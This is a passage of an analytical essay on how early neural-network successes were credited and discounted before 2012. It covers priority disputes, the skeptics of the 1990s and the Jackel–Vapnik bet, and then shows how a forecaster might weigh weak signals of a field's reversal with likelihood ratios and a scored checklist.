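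Werbos has a weak claim here because he contributed to backpropagation, which the committee did not cite, but Amari has a strong one. In 1972, ten years before Hopfield, he published a network that learned in the same way as a Hopfield network. Each unit in a Hopfield network is either +1 or −1, and the network stores patterns in the connections between units. To store the pattern (+1, +1, −1), it sets the connection between the first two units to +1, because they agree, and both connections to the third unit to −1. If it then starts from the faulty pattern (+1, +1, +1), the third unit receives −1 − 1 = −2 from the others and switches to −1, which restores the stored pattern. Schmidhuber acknowledges that Hopfield's paper added an analysis of how many patterns such a network can store.

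Schmidhuber called the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" in a March 2025 reply to an announcement of a panel discussion, *IAIFI Research Panel* (Bradford, 2025). The documents show that the laureates failed to cite earlier work, but not that either man copied it. Independent rediscovery was common in a field whose early papers were in Finnish, Russian, Japanese and German. The committee may still have been careless. Marcus quotes Hanson, a longtime defender of Hinton, agreeing that its members did not know the history of neural networks very well.

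The only direct replies to Schmidhuber that have been found are LeCun's from 2015 and Hinton's from 2020. Bengio and Hopfield may also have replied, but no reply from either has been found, nor has any reply from Hinton to the charge of plagiarism.

### Whose successes the histories include

These quarrels affect which early successes readers hear about. MIT Technology Review gives a common popular version, in which Hinton showed in 1986 that backpropagation could train a deep network and then waited 26 years for enough computing power. Readers of that account would conclude that there were no early signs of success. The *Nature* review included the check reader, which LeCun helped to build, and the speech results of Hinton's students. Schmidhuber complained that it left out LSTM's successes in speech from 2007 and in handwriting from 2009.

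Schmidhuber's 2013 timeline includes LSTM, the handwriting contests, the 2010 MNIST record and the traffic signs. It omits the check reader, ALVINN, the hybrid speech recognizers, Bengio's language model and Hinton's speech results. The 2015 critique adds a success that few histories mention. In 2009, a team whose system included convolutional networks won three competitions at TRECVID, the US government's yearly test of video analysis.

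Each of these writers remembered best what he or his colleagues had done, and all of them chose their milestones after 2012, when they knew which methods had succeeded. Schmidhuber added Ivakhnenko's networks to his history only between 2013 and 2015. Successes whose authors had no famous students or persistent advocates are the most likely to be missing from every list, so nobody can tell how many early signs there were by counting the ones people now cite.

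## Was it reasonable to discount the early successes?

People who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how predictable those events were, an error called hindsight bias. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave groups of readers the same account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then told each group a different outcome or none at all. Readers who were told an outcome generally rated it as more likely than readers who were told none. Anyone judging the doubters of the 1990s today also knows the outcome, so a fair judgment has to rest on what the doubters wrote and could have known at the time.

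"Discounting" also covers several kinds of behavior. Using an SVM was reasonable if it worked about as well as a neural network on the problem at hand. Rejecting a neural network paper, or telling students that neural networks had no future, required much better evidence.

### What the doubters wrote

In 1994 the journal *Statistical Science* published a review of neural networks by Cheng and Titterington, with comments from other specialists. In their *Comment*, Bienenstock and Geman saw a tendency "to somewhat exaggerate the successes". They wrote that after about ten years of intense activity, industry had few concrete applications, many supposed applications were really demonstrations, and specialized programs often did better. One example was NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce English text.

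They also argued that the successes would not spread to other problems. A method does well on new examples, they held, when its training examples cover the possibilities or its structure happens to suit the problem. Handwritten digits are simple shapes with very large training sets, and a nearest-neighbor classifier typically did nearly as well as a network on such problems, or better. A network that succeeded there was probably just interpolating between examples it had seen. Objects in photographs vary far more, so somebody would first have to design a representation that hardly changes with pose, shape or lighting. Learning such a representation from examples, they thought, was "nearly impossible with realistic training sets".

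That prediction held for 18 years. It failed once a realistic training set could contain 1.2 million labelled photographs, which nobody could have assembled in 1994. The claim about nearest neighbors was less accurate. On MNIST in 1998, plain nearest neighbors made about five times as many mistakes as LeNet-5, although versions that bent one image to fit another later caught up.

Bienenstock and Geman had a professional interest in the matter. They noted that neural networks were attracting government money and top science students while statistics departments complained that they could not find good students. They asked what one popular type of network was "if not a kernel method for regression with a picture". But they also thought the excitement had been good for science, and they called for less work on training networks and more on their design, which contributed a good deal to the success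 of the networks that won in 2012.

The other well-known skeptic, Leo Breiman of Berkeley, had helped to invent CART, a method that classifies by asking a series of yes-or-no questions arranged as a tree. In his comment on the 1994 review, he wrote that the early publicity for neural networks had put him off because it resembled the publicity for artificial intelligence a decade or two before. He had reason to be wary. Cardon and colleagues quote a 1958 newspaper report that the US Navy expected the Perceptron, an early neural network, to recognize its surroundings without human training. But Breiman had changed his mind after five years of going to neural network meetings. The people he met there judged every method by its error rate and happily used something else when it worked better.

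A year later, in *Reflections After Refereeing Papers for NIPS*, Breiman (1995) was harsher about fashion in machine learning, calling a network trained with backpropagation the field's "current panacea". As evidence, he compared results on images of healthy and diseased bones. Neural networks at the Mayo Clinic had classified 95% of the test images correctly, while a crude run of CART got 96%. He thought any reasonable method would do about as well.

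A gap of one point would need a test set of roughly 3,400 images to reach two standard errors, but Breiman was claiming a tie, and the example is good enough to support that. The example doesn't extend to harder problems. In the 1995 paper that introduced their version of the SVM, Cortes and Vapnik compared error rates on handwritten digits from the US mail. CART misread 17%, an ordinary two-layer network 5.9%, a convolutional network from Bell Labs 5.1% and the SVM about 4.3%. People misread 2.5%. The choice of method mattered a great deal on digits. The SVM did best, but with about 2,000 test images, its lead over the convolutional network was only some 16 digits, which could have been luck.

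### The appeal of a guarantee

Breiman thought that theory was not critical to progress in machine learning and that the field published far too many theorems. Many researchers disagreed. The blog post *To theory or not to theory* (2008) warmly recommended his essay but stated a preference for reading papers that offered theoretical insight.

SVMs had better theory, and one of Vapnik's results shows what that was worth. Take away one training example, train the SVM on the rest, and test it on the missing one. If the missing example was not a support vector, the boundary stays where it was and the SVM still gets the example right. So only support vectors can produce errors in this test, and on average

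error rate ≤ (number of support vectors) / (number of training examples)

The ten SVMs that Burges and Schölkopf trained on MNIST had 19,523 support vectors in total, or about 1,950 each out of 60,000 examples. This limits the error of each SVM, which decides whether an image is a particular digit, to about 3.3%. The ten limits add up to 33% for the whole digit reader. Its measured error rate was 1.4%, so the guarantee was sound but far too loose to be useful to a buyer.

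Theory was discouraging for neural networks. According to a common rule of thumb, a network with W weights needs about W/ε training examples to reach an error rate of ε. LeNet-5 had 60,000 weights, so it should have needed 6 million examples to reach 1% error, but it did so with 60,000. An engineer could conclude that the rule was too pessimistic, while a theorist could suspect that digits were a lucky case. The engineer had the stronger argument, because anyone could measure the error on new digits.

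*A Survey on Deep Learning Methods for Robot Vision* (2018) gives two theoretical reasons for the slow acceptance of deep networks. One was that training was not guaranteed to find the best solution. The other was a theorem that a shallow network can approximate any function, which made extra layers look unnecessary. But the theorem does not limit how many units the shallow network may need, or guarantee that training will find the right weights.

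Researchers also applied the convergence objection unevenly. In *The Future of Image Recognition*, slides for a panel discussion in about 2008, LeCun pointed out that non-convex learning had been essential in speech and handwriting, and he listed mixtures of bell-shaped curves alongside convolutional networks. Speech engineers had relied on those mixtures for two decades without a guarantee that training would find the best fit.

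The SVM's repeatable results were a more practical advantage, and a good reason for a graduate student with one computer and a deadline to choose it.

### The bet

Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik, who made a bet about the future of neural networks in 1995, were colleagues. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, recalls that she worked in Jackel's group at Bell Labs in the 1990s with Vapnik, LeCun, Bottou, Bengio and Cortes, and that the atmosphere was stimulating and competitive. The group developed the kernel version of the SVM in 1991, when Bernhard Boser programmed an algorithm of Vapnik's.

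Jackel and Vapnik signed two bets on March 14, 1995, each for one fancy dinner, with LeCun as a witness. In the first, Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand why big networks worked. The bet defined understanding as clear conditions and bounds, and Vapnik would still win if he worked out the bounds himself. In the second, Vapnik bet that by March 14, 2005 "no one in his right mind" would use neural networks essentially like those of 1995.

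Jackel lost the first wager because in 2000 nobody had bounds that came close to explaining the measured error rates. The question was still open in 2017, when Ali Rahimi, accepting a prize at NIPS, compared machine learning to alchemy because so many of its methods worked for reasons nobody understood. LeCun took the remark badly and answered in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that in the history of technology, working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them.

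Vapnik lost the second bet, because in 2005 banks were still using NCR's check readers, and Simard's convolutional network of 2003 was a close relative of LeNet-5. He would have had a much better chance if he had bet that most NIPS reviewers would have a low opinion of neural networks in 2005.

Both men co-authored the Bell Labs comparison of digit readers published in the year of the bet, so they disagreed about the same figures. They also agreed about a good deal. In *Neural Networks and Other Numerical Learning Techniques for Pattern Recognition*, an undated abstract from AT&T Labs, LeCun, Bengio, Vapnik and colleagues wrote that only a few learning methods could cope with complex inputs and very large numbers of examples, and they discussed neural networks and SVMs as members of one family. Since people this close to the evidence disagreed about what it implied, outsiders can hardly be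 blamed for guessing wrong.

### What the doubters passed over

Some of the evidence for neural networks was already in print by 1998. LeNet-5 needed little computation to run, and its error rate kept falling as the training set grew. LeCun's group predicted that the networks' advantage would grow with the databases, and anyone with a larger collection of images or recordings could test this. Speech researchers began to do so. In *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, Morgan, Ellis and colleagues (1999) studied how network size and the amount of training data interact when a hybrid system transcribes broadcast news.

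Skeptics in 1998 did not have the later evidence that learned features carry over from one task to another. Collobert and Weston reused the same word vectors for several language tasks in 2008, and Graves's network read Arabic and French in 2009 without anyone redesigning the measurements for each script.

The skeptics also could not know how much better the existing networks might have been. Karpathy tested this in 2022 by rebuilding the 1989 zip-code network. The original digits were no longer available, so he used the same number of MNIST digits, shrunk to the same size. LeCun's group had trained their network for three days on a workstation, and it misread 5.0% of its test digits. Karpathy's copy trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop and misread 4.1%.

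He then changed the training but kept the number of training digits and the size of the network the same. He used softmax outputs with a matching measure of error, a modern rule for setting the step sizes, digits shifted by a pixel, dropout and rectified units, and he trained for about four times as long. These changes cut the error rate by about 60%, to 1.6%. More training digits lowered it further.

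At 1989 speeds the longer training would have taken less than two weeks, so the original hardware could have produced a network of this quality. Neural networks therefore needed better training methods as well as the faster computers and larger datasets that Hinton and others give as the main explanation. Some of the methods, such as shifting the training images, were old, but dropout and the step-size rule came decades later. Finding the right combination took fast computers, because a researcher who waits three days for every result can't try many variations.

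Blaming the doubters would be hindsight bias. They judged neural networks by the scores people had achieved, and in 1995 they had no way of knowing that the same small network could do much better.

### Refused papers

Some of the discounting had little to do with scores. One sign is the complaint about "neural networks" in a title, which the organizers of NIPS 2000 passed on. Another is in LeCun's lecture slides (2013), which label a paper he wrote with Koray Kavukcuoglu and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato "rejected by every conference", beginning in 2008. The paper described a fast network trained to predict the result of sparse coding, a slow calculation that some of the best hand-designed vision systems also used. The label doesn't give the reviewers' reasons, and papers are rejected for many reasons.

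In early 2012, LeCun wrote to an organizer of CVPR, the computer vision conference, to withdraw a paper about labelling every part of a scene, such as road, sky and buildings. According to the letter, which soon circulated online, the system beat the published results on standard benchmarks, ran about ten times as fast as its competitors and learned all its own features. The reviewers had counted the learned features against the paper. LeCun said he was giving up on vision conferences. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted the paper that year.

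This record was made before the ImageNet result, so it carries more weight than the later interviews, though it gives only one side of a dispute, from an angry author. It also shows that the bias had limits. LeCun acknowledged that senior members of program committees had rescued quite a few of his earlier papers from bad reviews. CVPR also published his work on the painted toys in 2004 and the IDSIA group's results on photographs in 2012.

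Stories of persecution also tend to merge two sets of opponents, the symbolic school of AI and SVM researchers. When Cardon and colleagues write that neural networks were long "mocked and ostracized", they mean by the symbolic school, which had a kind of power that SVM researchers never had. Between 1964 and 1974, its small inner circle received 75% of the money that ARPA (later DARPA) and the US Air Force spent on AI research. After 1995, reviewers' tastes and students' choices slowed neural network research but didn't stop it, and anyone could enter the handwriting contests or ImageNet.

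### Why a better method may look worse at first

Even researchers without prejudice could reject promising new approaches. Bourlard (1995), in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, argued that judging ideas by whether they reduce the error rate often suppresses innovation. Engineers had tuned the leading speech recognition systems for years until they reached what he called a local minimum, where every small change makes things worse. Almost any sufficiently new approach would therefore raise the error rate at first, and a laboratory that kept only improvements would never get out of the local minimum.

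He gave cases where recognition had gotten worse before it improved, including one where the error rate first rose to 130%. (The rate can pass 100% because extra words count as errors too.) *Speech Communication*, the main journal of the field he was criticizing, published the full 27-page version by Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996), along with a reply, Flanagan's *Comments on 'Towards increasing speech recognition error rates'* (1996).

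The argument's weakness is that most ideas that raise the error rate are bad, and the error rate alone can't identify the few that aren't. Bourlard and his co-authors also had their own approach to defend. But later results fit their argument. Hybrid recognizers performed as well as the standard systems or slightly worse for some 15 years, and then the same design with deeper networks cut errors on telephone speech by a third.

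Each laboratory that stayed with the standard recognizer made a sensible choice. But nearly all of them made it, which left few people to find out what neural networks could do with more computing power.

### Verdicts by date

In 1998, SVMs and neural networks were nearly tied on digits, outsiders could not examine the check reader, and speech hybrids did not beat the best standard systems. Pomerleau had abandoned his own steering network for a few hand-designed rules. It was reasonable to choose SVMs and to doubt the forecast of LeCun's group, which rested on one network, one benchmark and three sizes of training set. But the same evidence gave no good reason to accept Vapnik's prediction that sensible people would stop using neural networks within seven years. The networks matched the best methods on digits and took less computation to run, and banks were paying for them.

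The doubters probably had their strongest case in 2003. Hitachi's SVM matched the best network's score on MNIST. Bengio's language model had taken weeks of computing to make only a small gain on news text, while counting word sequences took almost no computing. Other machine learning researchers had five years of steady results from kernels and Bayesian methods.

But few people seem to have acted on a warning in the paper by Simard and colleagues. Plain perceptrons did much better in that paper than they had in 1998, even without deformed training images, so researchers may have dropped neural networks because of scores that were already out of date. A careful skeptic in 2003 could have kept using SVMs and still rerun the old comparisons.

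By 2009 the answer depended on the field. In handwriting it was no longer reasonable to discount neural networks, since one had made about half as many errors as its nearest rival in a blind contest on French words. In speech the evidence was a gain of 6% on a small test, enough to justify an experiment but not a switch to neural networks. In vision, hand-designed features were clearly ahead on photographs. In his slides for the panel, LeCun conceded that learning features had not worked as well for objects as for handwriting, and he asked whether the field had the right learning algorithms.

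Hinton remembers more confidence than that. In an interview reprinted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, he says that he, Bengio and LeCun "all knew they [neural networks] were ultimately going to be the answer". He also concedes that in the 1990s other methods were easier for a novice and did as well or better on many problems. The three may well have been confident, but LeCun wrote his question before the outcome was known. By 2009, though, there was no excuse for the blanket claim that backpropagation couldn't train a useful network of several layers, because it had been training useful convolutional networks of that kind for a decade.

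The 2011 Switchboard result came from Microsoft and used a benchmark that the whole field trusted, so speech researchers who read it no longer had good reason to discount neural networks. Vision researchers still had an argument for doing so, because the traffic-sign contest used cropped pictures of objects designed to be easy to recognize. Schmidhuber stresses that his group's system made a third as many errors as its nearest machine competitor, but that competitor, from Sermanet and LeCun, was also a convolutional network. Vision researchers should have been more interested that both networks beat every system built on HOG features than in the margin between them.

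In 2011 it was still reasonable to doubt that neural networks would win on ImageNet, but much harder to justify not testing them. The labelled photographs had been available for a year, suitable graphics cards were on sale to gamers, and Cireşan's group had published its method. However, the experiment was more difficult than it looks now. Krizhevsky already had a fast program for the cards and still spent about a year adjusting his network. A vision laboratory that had assigned a student to the problem for a month might have reported in good faith that neural networks did not work on photographs.

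## How should a forecaster read weak signs that a field is about to reverse?

In 2011 the evidence for deep networks justified testing one on photographs, but it gave a vision researcher little reason to expect the network to win. Writers on business strategy call such evidence a weak signal, meaning that it is real but too ambiguous to settle the matter. The term comes from the management theorist H. Igor Ansoff, who wrote *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975) after the oil crisis had caught many large companies unprepared. Most of these companies had the modern forecasting and planning systems whose absence people had blamed for earlier surprises. Ansoff wanted managers to notice vague information earlier instead of waiting for better predictions.

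He ranked that information in five levels. At the lowest, a manager only senses that some disruption is possible. At higher levels the manager knows its source, then has some idea of its nature, size and timing, and at the top knows the concrete outcome. LeCun's group was somewhere in the middle in 1998. It had named the source of the change, networks trained on growing databases, but could not say when the change would come or how big it would be.

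Ansoff's idea of weak signals originally lacked an accurate definition, as Holopainen and Toivonen note in *Weak signals*, and later writers defined it in many different ways. Van Veen and Ortt (2021), in *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding*, reviewed 152 papers and found 68 definitions, the most popular of which appeared only five times. After a statistical analysis of the wording, they concluded that a signal is weak when it is "distant to the perceiver's frame of reference". So weakness depends on the observer as well as the evidence. For example, the French handwriting contest of 2009 was a strong signal to the people who lost it but a very weak one to someone who worked on photographs.

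Van Veen and Ortt also describe three filters that stop information on its way to a decision, and the history of neural networks has an example of each:

- People choose what to look at. Few vision researchers followed handwriting contests.
- People reject what doesn't fit their beliefs. Reviewers at CVPR counted learned features against LeCun's scene-labelling paper.
- Information gets lost between people. Hochreiter explained the fading error signal in a German thesis that most English readers never saw.

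The journalist who writes Understanding AI took a course on artificial intelligence at Princeton in the fall of 2008 and concluded that neural networks had become a backwater. Li's team was then creating ImageNet in the same building.

Ahlqvist and Uotila (2020), in *Contextualising weak signals*, object to the common picture of a signal that grows steadily from an embryo into a trend. Neural networks support the objection, since their reputation rose after 1986 and fell after 1995 while their scores kept improving. A worse problem for a forecaster is that people usually identify weak signals after the event, when they know what the signals pointed to. Beforehand, a forecaster has only candidates, most of which probably point to nothing. *Revisiting Ansoff's weak signals*, a review of the literature, found little research on how to analyze a signal once someone has detected it.

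### Updating by likelihood ratios

Probability theory supplies a method for weighing a candidate. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable it is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Simon Fraser University's *Bayes' theorem* gives the rule in terms of odds, where a probability P corresponds to odds of P / (1 − P):

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

To get back to a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds.

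The hypothesis needs a date, or nothing could refute it. One such claim is that by 2020 neural networks will be the leading method for processing photographs, speech and language. A forecaster in the mid-1990s might have given it a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19. The percentages below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim afterward |
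|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie with SVMs on MNIST | 55% | 50% | 1.1 | 5.5% |
| Check readers in banks | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 8% |
| Blind contest wins in 2009 | 60% | 20% | 3 | 21% |
| MNIST record in 2010 | 50% | 25% | 2 | 34% |

Multiplying the four ratios gives 9.9, and odds of 9.9 to 19 correspond to a probability of about 34%. The tie on MNIST hardly matters, because two good methods would probably tie on an easy benchmark whatever happened to them later.

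The contributions are easier to compare as logarithms, because the logarithms of likelihood ratios add, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains. In base 2, a likelihood ratio of 2 is one bit of evidence. The tie contributes 0.14 bits, the check readers 0.58, the contests 1.58 and the record 1, for a total of 3.3. Moving from 5% to even odds takes 4.2 bits, so the forecaster is still about one bit short.

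The calculation assumes that the four pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the claim is true. That is doubtful for the last two, because Schmidhuber worked on both and both involved handwritten characters. A laboratory unusually good at training networks on handwriting will probably keep setting handwriting records, whether or not networks ever take over speech and photographs. So the forecaster has to estimate how likely the 2010 record was, given the contest results, if the claim is true and if it is false. If those chances were 60% and 45%, the record multiplies the odds by only 1.33. Together, the contests and the record then multiply the odds by 4 instead of 6, and the probability comes to about 26%.

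The prior matters more than this correction. The same four ratios of 1.1, 1.5, 3 and 2 raise a prior of 1% to 9% and a prior of 10% to 52%. Two people could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether a reversal was likely, which may be roughly what happened between Jackel and Vapnik.

Another serious problem is that the table lists only successes. Convolutional networks did much worse than SIFT on Caltech-101, and Pomerleau replaced his steering network with hand-written rules. If the Caltech-101 failure was half as likely with a takeover coming as without one, its likelihood ratio is 0.5, which lowers 34% to 21% and 26% to 15%.

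Each of these figures justified a small experiment in 2010, but not abandoning SVMs. A department that gave the claim a 15% chance of being true could sensibly have asked one student to train a network on ImageNet.

### Telling a signal from noise

The ratios in the example came from nowhere in particular, and a forecaster would like some basis for choosing them. Six properties seem likely to make early success more informative:

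- The margin is larger than sampling error and the rival is a good one. A lead of four digits on MNIST would turn up often among methods with no future.
- The method improves with more data and computation, preferably faster than its rivals. It can then get better without any new idea.
- Independent teams get the result. One team's success may come from that team's skill.
- Someone else scores the test on data that the entrants have not seen.
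- The method works on several tasks without a redesign. Most methods suit some problem.
- Cost is the main obstacle, and the cost is falling.

Each early success in the next table gets one point for a yes, half a point for a partial yes and nothing for a no or an unknown. The scores are based on what people could have known at the time, and another reader might change several of them by half a point.

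| Early success | Clear margin | Gains from data and computation | Independent teams | Blind scoring | Several tasks | Falling cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check reader, 1995–97 | Unknown | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | 1 |
| Digit results, 1998–2003 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | 3 |
| Vehicles, 1989–2004 | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | 0.5 |
| Language models, 2000–10 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 4.5 |
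| Handwriting contests, 2009 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Unknown | 3 |
| Plain network, 2010 | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | 2.5 |

The check reader is a poor sign of a coming reversal because outsiders learned so little about it. Banks could also already afford the machine, so there was little reason to expect much more from falling costs. The vehicles are the worst signs, because RALPH, which used no neural network, soon drove much farther than ALVINN, and LAGR's published gain was in viewing distance rather than trips completed.

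Language modeling gave the strongest early sign of a reversal, though surprisingly few people changed their minds because of it. Groups in Montreal, Toronto, Brno and near Paris all found that networks predicted text better than word counts did, and Schwenk's network helped on every language and task he tried. His gains were small, but chance doesn't usually produce a gain every time. The networks needed enormous amounts of computing time, but that time was falling fast. A forecaster who read only one of these literatures in 2010 should perhaps have read this one. It is less clear that more data would have favored networks, since word counts also improved with more text, and Google had far more text than any network could process.

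Van Veen and Ortt also allow for signals that an observer creates by combining scattered information. A forecaster could have done this in 2010 instead of relying on one sign. By then, LeCun's group had reported gains from more data, Cireşan's group had made long training runs practical, and Li had released ImageNet.

The most visible measures of interest in ImageNet and CUDA, Nvidia's programming language for its cards, were discouraging. Understanding AI reports that CVPR gave the ImageNet paper a poster in 2009 instead of a talk. CUDA downloads peaked the same year and then fell for three years. A forecaster who treated popularity as a sign of promise would have rated both as less promising just before they mattered.

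### Early winners that did not take over

All six successes in the table belong to a method that eventually won, so a list of their properties proves little (survivorship bias). A forecaster also has to count the failed methods that had the same properties. Suppose that 40 methods have early successes and 4 of them go on to take over their field. If 3 of those 4 had support from independent teams, and so did 12 of the other 36, the likelihood ratio is 3/4 divided by 12/36, or 2.25. A method with such support then has a 3 in 15, or 20%, chance of taking over, compared with 10% for an early success picked at random.

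Fuzzy control is a good failure to start with, because around 1990 it had more products on sale than neural networks did. It grew out of Lotfi Zadeh's 1965 work on categories with blurred edges. An engineer writes rules such as "if the room is warm, run the fan slowly" and "if the room is hot, run it fast". A temperature can be partly both, so 26 degrees might count as 0.6 warm and 0.4 hot. If the rules set the fan to 40% and 90% of full speed, the controller runs it at 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 90 = 60%. Hitachi used fuzzy control to drive trains on the subway that opened in Sendai, Japan, in 1987, and Japanese companies soon put it into cameras and washing machines.

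Fuzzy control still runs plenty of equipment, but it did not become the general method for control, let alone for artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Charles Elkan pointed to a reason in 1993. The working controllers had few rules, usually well under a hundred, and did not chain them into longer arguments. He expected much larger fuzzy systems to have the usual problems of rule-based programs. Engineers wrote the knowledge by hand, so more data and computation would not have helped much.

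Genetic programming, which John Koza of Stanford developed from the late 1980s, is a harder case. The computer writes a population of random programs, scores each one on a task, and creates the next generation by swapping pieces among the better ones. By 2003 Koza and his co-authors had counted 36 results that they considered as good as a human designer's, many of them electronic circuits that reproduced patented inventions. They also stressed that their results became more impressive each time they got a much faster computer.

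A forecaster who cared most about scaling and falling costs would have put money on genetic programming. It lacked a clear margin over strong rivals on a shared test, since matching an old patent doesn't show that a method beats what engineers can do now. It has stayed a specialty. (Even that verdict has a date on it. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used language models to propose the changes in an evolving population of programs.)

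During the neural network boom of the late 1980s, researchers from many laboratories built networks that pronounced English text, recognized Japanese consonants, steered a van and read zip codes. Within about ten years most machine learning specialists had moved on. Some insiders had expected slow progress. Carver Mead, a pioneer of chip design who was working on neural networks, told *Wired* in 1994, "We're not going to take over the entire world in five years." In the same interview, which is in Elon University's database of old predictions, he advised anyone fighting an entrenched technology to find a problem where they had "a little bit of an edge", which describes check reading well.

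Whether the boom counts as a failure depends on the date by which networks were forecast to lead the field. Someone who said in 1988 that they would lead by 1998 was wrong, but someone who said 2018 was right. The second forecaster had to wait decades, and many of the people who joined the boom had changed subjects by then.

Winning a blind contest does not by itself show that a field is about to reverse. None of these three cases involved such a contest, but IBM's Watson won one. In February 2011 it played the television quiz *Jeopardy!* against the show's two most successful champions, on questions it had never seen, and finished with $77,147 against their $24,000 and $21,600. Watson combined many separate programs for analyzing clues and scoring possible answers. IBM tried to turn it into a business in medicine and sold most of what remained in 2022. The problem was that Watson did not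 spread easily to new subjects, because adapting it took a great deal of work.

| Early success | Clear margin | Gains from data and computation | Independent teams | Blind scoring | Several tasks | Falling cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy control, about 1990 | Unknown | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| Genetic programming, about 2003 | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | 4 |
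| Neural networks, about 1989 | Partly | Unknown | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3.5 |
| Watson, 2011 | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | No | 1.5 |

The four failures average 2.75 points and the six successes of the eventual winner average 2.4, so adding up points would have separated the two groups no better than guessing. Independent support, a spread of tasks and falling costs are all common among the failures.

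A clear margin over a strong rival is the only sign that none of the four failures fully showed. That fits what changed researchers' minds in speech and vision in 2011 and 2012, when neural networks beat systems that specialists had tuned for years. But four failures are very few, and all of them are famous. Most methods that did well for a year and then disappeared have been forgotten, and some of them surely beat a strong rival too.

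Selective reporting weakens even the best kind of evidence. In the worked example, a network has a 60% chance of winning any given contest if it will take over and a 20% chance if it won't, so one win has a ratio of 3. If networks entered five contests and the forecaster hears only that they won something, the ratio falls to about 1.5, because the chance of at least one win is 99% in the first case and 67% in the second. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Graves's 2009 contests, because the organizers published the losses along with the wins.

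### How far have people tested such rules?

The general habit of updating on evidence has been studied fairly well. Much of the research comes from forecasting tournaments, in which volunteers gave probabilities for world events and were scored once the outcomes were known. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) compared how forecasters of different skill revised their estimates. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes. Less skilled forecasters tended to confirm their first judgment or to make rare, large changes.

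People can learn this to some extent. Scientific American describes an experiment in which about half the forecasters, chosen at random, received an hour of training. They then updated more often and in smaller steps than the control group, and they were more accurate. Mellers et al. (2014) tested training, teamwork and grouping the best performers together in experiments within a tournament, and all three improved accuracy.

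These findings support the small ratios of 1.1 and 1.5 in the worked example more than they support any particular list of properties. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* describes a set of tournament questions that looked ahead a few weeks to several months, whereas fourteen years passed between LeNet-5's published score and the ImageNet contest of 2012. Someone who judged neural networks in 1998 therefore had to wait over a decade to learn whether their updates were the right size, which a forecaster who updates weekly on an election learns quickly.

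Skill at short-term questions may not carry over to technical reversals. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding tournament records, to predict progress in several technologies. In 2025 it reported that the superforecasters had given AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. One surprise can't show that either group was badly calibrated, since 2% events do happen, but the superforecasters did worse here than the experts despite their records for careful updating.

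Testing the six properties directly would take many past cases, scored by people who did not know the outcomes. Even a simple check of a forecaster's probabilities takes a fair number of cases. Suppose a forecaster gives each of n possible reversals a 30% chance, but the true rate is 10%. The standard error of the observed share is about √(0.3 × 0.7 / n), so it takes about 21 cases for the 20-point gap to reach two standard errors. Machine learning has not had 21 reversals on this scale. A researcher could borrow cases from medicine or engineering, but would have to assume that fields reverse in similar ways.
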